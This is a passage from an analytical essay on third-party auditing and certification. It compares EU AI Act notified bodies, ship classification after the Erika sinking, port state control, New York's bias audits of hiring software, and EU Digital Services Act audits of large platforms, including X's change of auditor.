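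The rules on later visits are weaker. The AI Act requires periodic audits, during which the certifier "may" carry out more tests. The old device directive allowed surprise visits without requiring them, so the EU court found no general duty to make them. The 2017 device regulation introduced that duty, but the AI Act omits it for the systems it covers on its own. Surprise visits matter even more for software, because a provider can change its system overnight without leaving physical evidence such as barrels of the wrong gel.

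Article 31 requires notified bodies to be independent of the providers they assess and bars them from helping to design the systems. But the provider still chooses and pays the notified body. Langenbucher says providers choose among the notified bodies in their own member state, but Article 43 lets them choose any notified body. As with medical devices, a provider must declare that it has not made the same application elsewhere, and notified bodies must tell one another about refusals. These rules make it harder to try one certifier after another, but they don't stop a provider from starting with the one that has the most lenient reputation.

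National authorities again do most of the supervision of certifiers. Other member states and the Commission can object to a designation, and the Commission can investigate a notified body whose competence is in doubt. But the Act did not adopt the joint inspections that the EU introduced for device certifiers after the PIP scandal. It does allow fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for notified bodies that break its rules. In the simple model above, these fines raise S but do little to raise p, because someone still has to discover the bad certificate.

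People harmed by a badly certified system are in much the same position as Schmitt was. Notified bodies must carry liability insurance, but the Act does not specify whether it must cover claims from injured people or only claims from the provider. Langenbucher thinks it more likely that only the provider's claims are covered. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software makers but not certifiers. A separate AI liability proposal, which the Commission withdrew in October 2025, would not have covered certifiers either. Claimants will have to rely on national law, and the PIP litigation shows how long it can take to find out what that law requires.

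None of these rules helps with the loan model, which no outsider has to examine. Its developer may still hire a notified body voluntarily, perhaps because an insurer insists or a certificate would be useful in court. But a certifier can lose a voluntary client more easily than one like PIP, which cannot sell implants the certifier rejects until it finds another certifier. If the certifier refuses to approve the loan model, the developer can end the contract, assess the model itself and sell it with the same CE mark.

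## Ship inspection: owners who choose their flag and their inspector

European device makers choose their certifier, but they all have to meet the same EU rules. Shipowners also choose which government is responsible for their ships. Every merchant ship registers in a country, its flag state, which is supposed to make sure the ship meets international safety conventions wherever it sails. Panama, Liberia, Malta and others run open registries, which accept ships with foreign owners. Critics call these flags of convenience, because an owner may pick one for its low taxes or light supervision.

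A ship registered in Liberia may never go there, so open registries usually leave surveys to classification societies. These are private organisations, such as Lloyd's Register, Bureau Veritas and the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), with their own technical rules for hulls and machinery. A ship that meets the rules is "in class", which insurers and charterers normally expect. The same society often issues the flag state's safety certificates. The owner chooses the society and pays it for both jobs.

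If a surveyor finds badly corroded steel and won't renew a ship's class until the owner replaces it, the owner can pay for the repair or look for another classification society that will accept less new steel or a later deadline. If the flag state recognises only strict societies, the owner can change flags as well. People in shipping call these moves class-hopping and flag-hopping. Fear of losing clients may lead strict societies to soften their surveys even when no owner moves.

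### The *Erika*

On 12 December 1999 the tanker *Erika* broke in two in a storm off Brittany. It was carrying 30,884 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, much of which washed up along several hundred kilometres of French coast. CPEM's *Report of the Enquiry into the Sinking of the Erika*, the official French inquiry, found that the 24-year-old ship had sailed under three open-registry flags and eight names, and that four societies had classed it. Two Liberian companies controlled the Maltese company that owned the ship, and the inquiry could not establish for certain who controlled those two.

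The last two societies were Bureau Veritas and RINA, an Italian society that took over in June 1998. Both knew about corrosion in the ballast tanks, which hold seawater to keep a ship stable.

| Date | Survey by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 1997 | Bureau Veritas | Two ballast tanks in unacceptable condition, with steel up to 19% thinner than when new |
| February 1998 | RINA, before accepting the ship | Deck plating 18% to 68% thinner, with holes; unacceptable without major repairs |
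| June to August 1998 | RINA, in a shipyard in Montenegro | About 100 tonnes of steel replaced; RINA's highest class awarded |
| August 1999 | RINA | Only the engine and the inert gas system examined |
| November 1999 | RINA | More thinning in the ballast tanks; measurements required by the end of January |

RINA's first surveyor wrote a damning report on the Erika, and the ship's manager, an Italian company called Panship, then put off the transfer to RINA. RINA accepted the ship only after a large repair. These surveys don't fit a simple story of an owner finding a lenient inspector. After the sinking, however, Liability Risk and Insurance's *Others sink in Erika's wake* cited the ship's four classification societies as a sign that switching between societies was too easy.

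RINA did not supervise that repair closely enough. Its surveyor was not there the whole time, and the inquiry thought that 7,000 thickness measurements were too few for a ship of that size. Some of the new deck plates recovered from the wreck were 12 millimetres thick instead of 16. In November 1999 a RINA surveyor again saw signs of corrosion, but let the ship sail and gave the owner about two months to have the steel measured. The *Erika* sank 18 days after that survey ended. TÜV could argue that it had seen no reason to suspect PIP, but RINA had seen the corrosion and chosen a mild response when a strict one would have cost its client money.

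Malta, the flag state, did worse. In August 1999 RINA audited Panship, found serious failings and recommended that Malta suspend the company's safety-management certificate, which only Malta could do. RINA had reported against a paying client, but Malta, which was meant to supervise both, ignored the report. CPEM thought that a suspension might have changed what happened next. Malta had also arranged its own survey of the *Erika* that May, but the owners paid the company that carried it out.

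### Liability where the oil came ashore

France prosecuted RINA although the *Erika* was a foreign ship that had sunk outside French territorial waters. In January 2008 a Paris court convicted RINA, the oil company Total (which had chartered the ship), the owner's representative and the president of Panship. It held the four jointly liable for €192.8 million, according to the IOPC Funds, which compensate victims of tanker spills. The insurer ITIC's *Erika* (2024) recounts that experts appointed by the French courts had concluded that RINA should have been able to detect the corrosion in its 1999 surveys. Marine Link's *RINA Report Spreads Blame In Ship's Loss* (2000) reported that RINA's own investigation had blamed the loss on a crack that was "misjudged and mishandled" during the ship's last 18 hours.

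France's highest court upheld RINA's conviction in September 2012, nearly 13 years after the sinking. Its ruling, summarised in the CML CMI Database of maritime judgments, confirmed that a coastal state can try such a case when the damage is serious. The maximum fine was only €375,000, according to Lloyd's List's *Total, Rina and owner guilty of Erika pollution*, but RINA also paid €35.8 million to civil claimants.

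Spain had less success after the tanker *Prestige* sank off its coast in November 2002. It sued the ship's classification society, ABS, in New York for $1 billion. Spain claimed that ABS had negligently passed the ship six months before the disaster, according to Conflict of Laws' *ABS not responsible for the Prestige disaster*. In 2012 an American appeals court ruled for ABS. The court found too little evidence that ABS had been reckless, so it did not decide whether a classification society owes a coastal state any duty of care, according to Justia's *Reino De Espana v. Bureau of Shipping* (2012).

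These cases concern different ships, so they are a weaker comparison than the PIP litigation. But any penalty was distant and hard to predict for RINA's surveyors in 1999, as it was for TÜV's auditors.

### Inspections in port

Ports can act much sooner. Under port state control, a country inspects foreign ships in its ports, whatever their flag, and detains unsafe ones until the owner fixes them. European countries and Canada coordinate their inspections through the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU). Its members carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025, of which 688 (4.18%) led to detention, according to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). They can also ban a ship from their ports, usually after repeated detentions, and did so 19 times that year.

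The Paris MoU ranks flags by their record over three years. It treats a detention rate of 7% as the limit and allows for chance. For a flag with N inspections, the two thresholds are

0.07N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N))

With 100 inspections, the formula gives 7 plus or minus 4.7 detentions. Flags with 12 or more go on the Black List, those with two or fewer on the White List, and the rest on the Grey List.

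| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands | 299 | 0 | 0% | White |
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Malta | 3,637 | 101 | 2.8% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

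"Flag of convenience" is a poor guide to how safe a ship is. Malta's ships do better than average, and the largest open registries are on the White List. But the White List is not very demanding, since Panama is on it despite a detention rate well above average.

The Paris MoU also ranks classification societies, counting only detentions for defects that the society was responsible for. ABS, which classed the *Prestige*, had five such detentions in 6,270 inspections (0.08%), and RINA, which classed the *Erika*, had 25 in 6,878 (0.4%). Both are now in the top category. At the bottom, the Hellas Naval Bureau of Shipping had six in 106 (5.7%), and a group of small societies listed together as "Other" had 35 in 342 (10.2%).

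Hansa's *Paris MoU sees an increase in the number of ships detained* reports that these rankings feed into each ship's risk profile. Inspectors use the profile to decide which ships to board, so an owner who picks a poorly ranked flag or classification society can expect more inspections.

Port inspectors have trouble checking inside a tanker's tanks, though, because tankers load and unload in port. They boarded the *Erika* eight times between April 1996 and November 1999 and detained it twice, but never thoroughly examined its internal structure. Inspectors also differ in how thorough they are. In May 1998 Norwegian inspectors found 11 deficiencies, including hull corrosion, and asked for the ship to get priority at future inspections. Italian inspectors ended that priority a year later, after an "extended" inspection that covered only the ship's certificates. A society can therefore have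 an excellent record in port and still be missing corrosion inside tanks.

### Why flags differ

Cameroon's detention rate does not isolate the effect of its supervision, because a lenient registry may attract ships in poor condition as well as fail to improve them. Owners of such ships have more reason to look for an undemanding flag.

Differences in ship type can also distort comparisons between flags' detention rates. In 2025 Paris MoU inspectors detained general cargo ships in 6.8% of inspections and container ships in 2.0%. With typical supervision, a flag whose fleet was 80% general cargo ships and 20% container ships would have a detention rate of about 5.8%, while a flag with the proportions reversed would have a rate of 2.9%. But ship type can't explain Cameroon's rate, which is nearly five times that of general cargo ships as a whole. Its ships must be unusually bad for their type,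 whether they were already in that condition when they joined the flag or deteriorated afterwards.

Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, followed 7,500 ships over six years. Ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change flag and classification society, as were ships that had changed before. We would expect this if owners were escaping strict inspectors. Some of the changes may have another cause, because old ships are often sold and a new owner may prefer a different flag.

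Port inspections may even encourage owners to switch flags or classification societies. A ship's flag and society affect its chance of inspection, so the owner of a bad ship gains by moving it to a flag with a better record. The ranking then works only if flags and societies with good records turn such ships away. They have some reason to do so, because each detention counts against them.

Societies already had rules about transfers when the *Erika* moved from Bureau Veritas to RINA. RINA had to take over Bureau Veritas's outstanding recommendations and report back to it. But in November 1999, 17 months after the transfer, an inspector for the oil company Exxon noted that some of the drawings required for the transfer were still missing. CPEM recommended that the old society hand over its complete file. This would stop an owner from hiding a ship's history, but the new society could still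 judge that history more leniently.

### Whether port inspections make ships safer

In *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, Cariou, Mejia and Wolff used Swedish records from 1996 to 2001 and found that, across 874 repeat inspections, reported deficiencies fell by 63% from one inspection to the next. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because inspectors tend to pick ships that look bad, and a ship with an unusually long list of deficiencies one year will tend to have a shorter list the next. Owners may also fix only the deficiencies that inspectors can see.

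Accidents are a better test. In data covering 183,000 port inspections and 11,000 accidents, inspections had a measurable effect on the probability of very serious accidents, but not of lesser ones. The Tokyo MoU, which covers Asia and the Pacific, credits its inspections with a falling accident rate and points to a strong correlation between accident and detention rates, according to *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*. The correlation is weak evidence that inspections prevented accidents, because both rates would also have fallen if ships had become safer for other reasons.

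Detention rates alone can't show whether stronger enforcement makes ship inspection more credible, because they are as ambiguous as the PCAOB's deficiency rates. The Paris MoU's detention rate rose from about 3% in 2019 to 4.18% in 2025, and the Paris MoU found no single cause when it analyzed the defects.

It is also hard to tell whether the rankings have driven owners away from lenient flags. From 2023 to 2025, the ten Black List flags accounted for only about 5% of Paris MoU inspections but about 20% of detentions. Their share of inspections may be low because the rankings keep such ships out of European ports, or because most of them would have traded elsewhere anyway.

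### How a port can discipline a distant inspector

Even without better studies, the way port inspections change incentives is fairly clear. Port inspectors can board a ship that has a full set of certificates, find that the certificates are wrong and detain the ship, whereas the countries where PIP sold its implants had to accept TÜV's certificate. In the simple model, port inspections raise p, the chance that someone exposes a false report, even if the flag state never checks.

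It also changes what the client wants. Most plants in Gujarat preferred lenient auditors because a false report protected them. A shipowner who trades with Europe has less use for a false certificate, because the certificate won't prevent a detention and using a society with a bad record brings more inspections. Such an owner may find a strict society worth the higher repair bills. That reduces G, the society's gain from leniency, although the owner still chooses and pays the society.

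A port has power over a ship only if the ship needs to call there. The Paris MoU warns of substandard ships that pass along its members' coasts without entering port, and of "false flags" and fraudulent certificates. If a ship does call at Rotterdam or Gdynia, its classification society's mistakes can delay it and cost the owner money, even if no one in the flag state supervises the society. Software doesn't have to pass through a port, which complicates any attempt to copy this system for AI.

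## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

Most employers that use automated hiring tools rent them from companies that may be based anywhere, so the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) regulates the employers who hire in the city. Before they can use the software to screen applicants for a job there, an independent auditor must have tested it for bias within the past year. Enforcement began in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes New York as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

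### What an employer has to do

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or classify job applicants or candidates for promotion. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, which the city's rule defines narrowly. Software meets this test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Software that searches for potential candidates who haven't applied is exempt.

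The law bars anyone who helped develop, sell or use the software from auditing it, along with anyone who works for the employer or the vendor or has a financial interest in either. But the employer or the vendor still chooses and pays the auditor. The city has no list of approved auditors, and the law imposes its duties, and therefore its fines, on employers and employment agencies.

For software that selects applicants, the auditor calculates the share of each group that is selected, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest share. The result is the *impact ratio*. If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. The auditor repeats this for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Hispanic women. For software that scores applicants, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores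 above the median for all applicants.

American agencies generally follow the federal "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group, though not as proof of illegal discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In one of the city's own examples of a valid audit, Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33, because three of 12 scored above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men. An employer could publish that result and keep using the software without breaking this law, although other laws still forbid discrimination.

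The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, including the source of the data, the figures for each group and the number of applicants the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the software at least ten business days before using it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year.

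### Why nobody can count the missing audits

For a study by Wright and colleagues, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for more than a year and found 44 reports, which contained 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report, but the audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

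Some employers without an audit may not need one, because not all tracking software scores or selects people. Each employer also decides for itself whether the law applies, based on how its managers use the software. An employer needs an audit if it gives the score more weight than any other factor, so two employers can rent the same program and only one may need an audit. Of 26 employers who replied to questions from Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders can't check this, so they can't tell whether a missing audit is legal, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

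Some of the missing audits do exist. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors told Groves and colleagues (2024) that clients had paid for an audit of software covered by the law and then declined to post it. An employer may have good reason to withhold an audit, because a low impact ratio could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more than the city's fines. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may consider breaking the city's law the safer choice.

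The published results partly fit this explanation. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, whereas auditors told Groves and colleagues that many hiring tools, if not most, fail that rule. But in Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Employers therefore sometimes publish unflattering results, although one low ratio among many is not very damning, especially if it concerns a small group.

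### Two complaints in two years

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and at first it mostly waited for complaints. In June 2025, its then commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for that. Mayuga said there had been few complaints and promised to continue an "education-first approach" (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

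A technology vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports two complaints in two years. Applicants are poorly placed to complain because DCWP asks for the name and type of the tool, and someone who received no notice may not know that software was involved.

New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff made test complaints to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits, adds that one caller was told to complain to the employer instead.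 It puts the number of test calls at only 12, so the percentage is rough. Misrouting also can't explain most of the lack of complaints, because even if three-quarters of real complaints never reached DCWP, the two it received would imply a total of only about eight.

The Comptroller's staff also rechecked 32 companies whose published audits DCWP had reviewed. DCWP had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way employers had posted the results. DCWP had not used its own formal procedure for its reviews or consulted the city's technology office. The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits, so the check excluded every employer that had published nothing.

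Gerchick and colleagues found similar defects. In 86% of audits, they could not find the date when the employer first used the software, although the law requires employers to publish it. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, though some of the other employers may have stopped using the software. An official with a checklist could catch most such problems.

### What the city has done since

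DCWP agreed to carry out ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, consult technical experts, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year and, where appropriate, ask for demonstrations of the software. But it declined to look for violations that no one has complained about, to study why so few people complain, or to investigate all 17 potential violations.

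DCWP said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to depend on complaints. The first claim is weak because the city can't rule out violations, given the same uncertainty that prevents researchers from counting them. The second may no longer hold. A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has given DCWP more money and staff, and Sam Levine, who became commissioner in early 2026, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement and to list the hiring tools they use. In the autumn Levine announced an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

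The bias audits themselves show less sign of change. In August 2026 DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still offered employers the 2023 rule and guidance. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025, while the Comptroller described such actions as rare and said that DCWP had not checked whether employers fixed the problems. It is unclear whether anyone has paid a fine. In the Washington Legal Foundation's (2026) August summary of recent developments, the New York item was the Comptroller's report, published eight months earlier.

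### Audits that follow the rules and reveal little

Perfect enforcement would still leave many audits uninformative. The most common reason is that applicants often don't state their sex or race. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for well over half. Under the rule, auditors must leave these people out of the calculations and report how many there were. They may not estimate anyone's sex or race from other information.

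To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest selection rates that a group might really have had. If *s* of a group's *n* known applicants got through, and another *x* applicants are unknown but might all belong to the group, then

s/(n + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

If another 20 people in the earlier example had applied without stating their sex, and the men's selection rate stayed at 50%, the women's impact ratio could be any of the following.

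| The 20 unknown applicants | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as the rule requires | 40 of 100 | 0.80 |
| All women, none selected | 40 of 120 | 0.67 |
| All women, all selected | 60 of 120 | 1.00 |
| Ten women, none selected | 40 of 110 | 0.73 |

Among audits that disclosed how many applicants were of unknown sex or race, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the worst case is unlikely, since it puts every unknown applicant in one group. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the others, 28% of the ratios could still have been below 0.8. Neither figure means that the software was biased. Even if an employer follows the rule exactly, its audit might not show whether the software passes the four-fifths test.

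Another 16% of reports relied on "test data", meaning data that did not come from real use of the software. The rule allows this when there is too little real data for a "statistically significant" audit, but DCWP lets the auditor decide what that means and sets no standards for the test data. Some auditors used a random-number generator to score imaginary applicants, and one set of test data gave every group the same selection rate. Such audits provide almost no evidence of how the software treats real people.

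Even an audit that uses real data may rely mostly on other employers' records. Employers that use the same software can share an audit as long as each contributes its own records, if it has any. Readers usually can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. Gerchick and colleagues found apparently identical results for HireVue's tools in reports posted by the airline JetBlue, the drug company Pfizer and others. Sharing results this way may be legal, but employers can set different cut-off scores for the same tool, so one company's applicants may fare much worse than the shared figures suggest.

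The median is also a poor substitute for a real cut-off score. If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and half of each group score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, women get interviews at a third of the men's rate. An auditor following the rule exactly would miss this disparity.

The rules specify even less about how an auditor should work. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules let the auditor, or some future standards body, decide how to gain access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that they had trouble getting the data they needed, and worried that less scrupulous people could use this freedom to pick flattering data. DCWP could question an auditor's choices, but it would struggle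 to penalise an employer for a choice the rules permit.

### If the city enforced the same law harder

Nobody has tested what stronger enforcement of Local Law 144 would do. Regular checks would probably get more employers to commission and post audits, because an employer that posts nothing runs little risk. Higher fines alone might achieve less, because the chance of being fined has been close to zero.

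But the law is also easy for employers to avoid. An employer that relies mainly on a software score could give an interview equal weight, and the law might no longer apply. One employer told Wright and colleagues that, to comply, it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. Stricter enforcement could therefore reduce the number of audits, and researchers would struggle to tell whether employers had given up biased software or just changed how they describe their use of it.

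Enforcement against employers may also do little to improve audit quality. The law doesn't forbid any audit result, so an employer has less reason to want a false report than a polluting factory in Gujarat did, and it can keep a bad report to itself. It still has reason to prefer an auditor who finds high ratios. Almost all the 2024 reports came from the same auditor as the year before. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. The auditor may not have failed any tools, or its clients may have kept the failures private, but in either case job applicants have little reason to trust the passes.

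The city could test whether enforcement improves audits by choosing some employers at random and checking their audits against the original applicant records. If those employers and their auditors then did better work than the rest, the improvement would be due to enforcement. The EU's audits of large online platforms carry far larger penalties, but they differ from New York's in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of enforcement.

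## Europe's audits of large online platforms, and X's change of auditor

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must commission and pay for an independent audit every year. These services include Facebook, TikTok, Amazon's store, Google Search and Wikipedia. A DSA audit covers nearly all of a platform's obligations under the Act, from its complaint forms to its recommendation algorithms, whereas New York's audits test hiring software for one kind of bias. If a platform breaks the rules, the European Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

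Articles 34 and 35 contain the broadest duties. Each platform must assess the "systemic risks" its service creates, for example to elections, public health or children, and take reasonable measures to reduce them. There is no settled standard for an adequate assessment.

### What the law asks of auditors

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act and a more detailed Commission regulation set the audit rules. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) summarises them. An auditor must not have sold related services to the platform in the previous 12 months, its fee must not depend on the result, and it must step aside after ten consecutive years. It must also have expertise in risk management and technology. The platform must give the auditor access to data, staff, premises and algorithms.

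For each duty, the auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". It must reach that conclusion with "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of certainty, or explain why it can't. The platform then has a month to reply. It may reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons and proposes another way to comply.

A negative conclusion on any one duty makes an audit's overall opinion negative, so the overall opinion carries little information and the conclusions on individual duties are more useful. A platform with 60 duties and an independent 3% chance of failing each would get a negative overall opinion 84% of the time. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found negative overall opinions for 19 of 23 services.

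The rules set no benchmarks for most of those duties and leave auditors to choose their methods. During the public consultation, large audit firms objected that this would make audits hard to compare and might weaken auditors' independence.

Auditors receive little supervision under the DSA. The Commission can demand information from an auditor when it investigates a platform, but the DSA creates no body like the PCAOB to routinely inspect auditors' files or repeat their tests. Accounting firms still answer to national regulators for their audits of company accounts. DSA auditors also seem to face little risk of being sued. In *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), an audit of the social network formerly called Twitter, BDO accepts no responsibility to anyone but X, to the extent the law allows. The DSA therefore combines heavy penalties for platforms with weak oversight of their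 auditors, much as Gujarat did before its experiment.

### A first round of mostly procedural checks

Nineteen services published their first audits in late 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of them, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* Wikipedia chose Holistic AI, a smaller specialist firm, and X chose the consultancy FTI Consulting.

Albert, of the University of Amsterdam's DSA Observatory, reviewed the risk management conclusions in all 19 reports. Most were positive, sometimes with comments, and were based on procedure. Auditors checked that a platform had a documented process, had linked each risk to some measure, and had paperwork that matched the Act's requirements. For example, a platform must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a "critical impact". At least three auditors recommended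 clearer internal policies on when to do this. They did not say whether any particular feature should have been assessed, which would have required deciding what "critical" means.

EY avoided such decisions when it audited Facebook, according to Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*. Its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, stated that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation. EY copied its audit criteria from the text of the law and added Meta's definitions where they existed. For instance, Meta had decided that users "frequently" post manifestly illegal content once they have seven violations in a year, after which it blocks them for 24 hours. Holznagel found no instance of EY questioning Meta's definitions. When an auditor accepts a platform's definitions in this way, the platform can pass the audit by meeting a lenient standard it set itself.

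The reports also exclude much of what makes these platforms risky. EY's audit of YouTube gives no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the platform's algorithms. EY's stated reason was that algorithms may not work as intended, but Holznagel considers that a reason to test them.

### Algorithms and transparency reports

Some duties concerning algorithms are more specific, so auditors have less excuse for checking only paperwork. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors tested three of these duties at four social media services. Two researchers read each audit report in full, and the team recorded the auditor's methods, evidence, stated limits and conclusions.

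| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the service recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to find | Could not establish that the settings worked throughout the period |
| Show minors no ads based on profiling | Said it had validated the sorting of minors from adults, but gave no method or error rate | Accepted users' stated ages; Meta showed known minors no ads at all | Left age checks unexamined because of a Commission investigation |
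| Target no ads using sensitive data, such as health or political views | Checked that advertisers could not select such categories | Relied on contracts that made others responsible for the data | Tested a filter that blocked forbidden keywords |

None of the methods in the last row would catch an advertiser who reached people with a certain illness by targeting their harmless-looking hobbies. Solarova and colleagues also noticed that KPMG reached negative conclusions where it admitted the limits of its evidence, while EY passed YouTube without showing how accurate YouTube's age checks were. An auditor could conclude that admitting such limits makes its client look worse. But the sample has only two audit firms, and the researchers saw only the public versions of the reports, so the confidential annexes may contain better tests.

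They would add tests with simulated users, which means creating accounts, giving them a history and recording what the platform shows them. In earlier research of this kind, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to some accounts, although those accounts had never commented on anything. Such tests could also serve as backchecks, because outsiders can run many of them without the platform's help.

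Auditors did better with duties that involve numbers. Zornetta examined what all 19 reports concluded about platforms' published figures on content moderation. About a third of the services fell short on the basic reporting duty. Deloitte applied Zalando's method to the retailer's internal data and got different numbers from those Zalando had published. EY found that YouTube had missed its own four-day target for 14% of the moderation decisions it sent to a public EU database. For LinkedIn, Deloitte gave no conclusion and reported that the company had no documented list of the steps behind its figures.

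These firms were evidently willing to report a paying client's failures, at least when they could cite a number. They were much less critical where criticism required interpreting the law. Zornetta also found few systematic comparisons between platforms' reports and the EU database, even though such comparisons can reveal errors.

### Two auditors, one platform

The Commission began investigating X in December 2023, partly over its risk management. FTI still gave conclusions on the duties under investigation, and was the only first-round auditor to reach negative conclusions on risk management. X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) reproduces these findings. FTI had seen no evidence that X assessed risks in a "robust and effective way". X's only measure of whether its safeguards worked was the number of harmful posts that its own systems had missed and users had reported. FTI also wanted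 X to examine its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, which leaves some borderline posts up but limits their spread. X had treated the policy only as a way to reduce risk, when it could also create risk.

X carried out many of FTI's smaller recommendations, such as repairing its contact pages, but declined those on risk management. It argued that the law was uncertain, that the Commission's decision might clarify it, and that FTI's findings might conflict with that decision. A company can reasonably want to avoid redesigning its procedures twice, but two years after opening its investigation, the Commission had still not ruled on X's risk management, so waiting left FTI's criticisms unaddressed.

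X then hired BDO, a large accounting firm, for the second audit. BDO gave no conclusion on the ten duties under investigation. It explained that it had not seen enough of the Commission's reasons or benchmarks to identify the risks and design suitable tests.

| Duty | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 | Commission, by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess what influences systemic risks | Negative | No conclusion | Still investigating |
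| Reduce those risks | Negative | No conclusion | Still investigating |
| Keep a public archive of ads | Positive with comments | No conclusion | Breach |
| Give researchers access to public data | Compliant | No conclusion | Breach |
| Protect minors | Negative | Positive, perhaps with comments | Not part of the investigation |
| Report on moderators' numbers and language skills | Negative | Positive | Not part of the investigation |

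The last two rows show that X's audit results became more favourable when it changed auditor. FTI had reached nine negative conclusions by Zornetta's count, while BDO reached none and left X with no recommendations to carry out. X may have fixed some of the problems in the meantime, or BDO may have been easier to satisfy. In 2024 X had rejected FTI's recommendation for stronger age checks, arguing that few minors use X and that the DSA doesn't require platforms to collect extra personal data to identify them.

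Part of BDO's audit was also quite light. X reported that 14 duties had never come into play in the ten months under review, so BDO checked only whether X had a process for them. One was the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. A sceptical auditor might have questioned whether a network of X's size really had no such users in that time.

But FTI was not consistently tough or accurate. It passed X on sending its moderation decisions to the EU database, although X had reported 19,828 automated decisions against posts and the database listed none as automated. It also passed X on the ad archive and on researchers' access to data, and the Commission later found X in breach on both. The Commission's ruling is the closest thing here to a backcheck, though X intends to challenge it in court. FTI seems to have been more willing than its peers to criticise X's risk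 management, but not reliably better at finding problems.

### Was X shopping for a lenient auditor?

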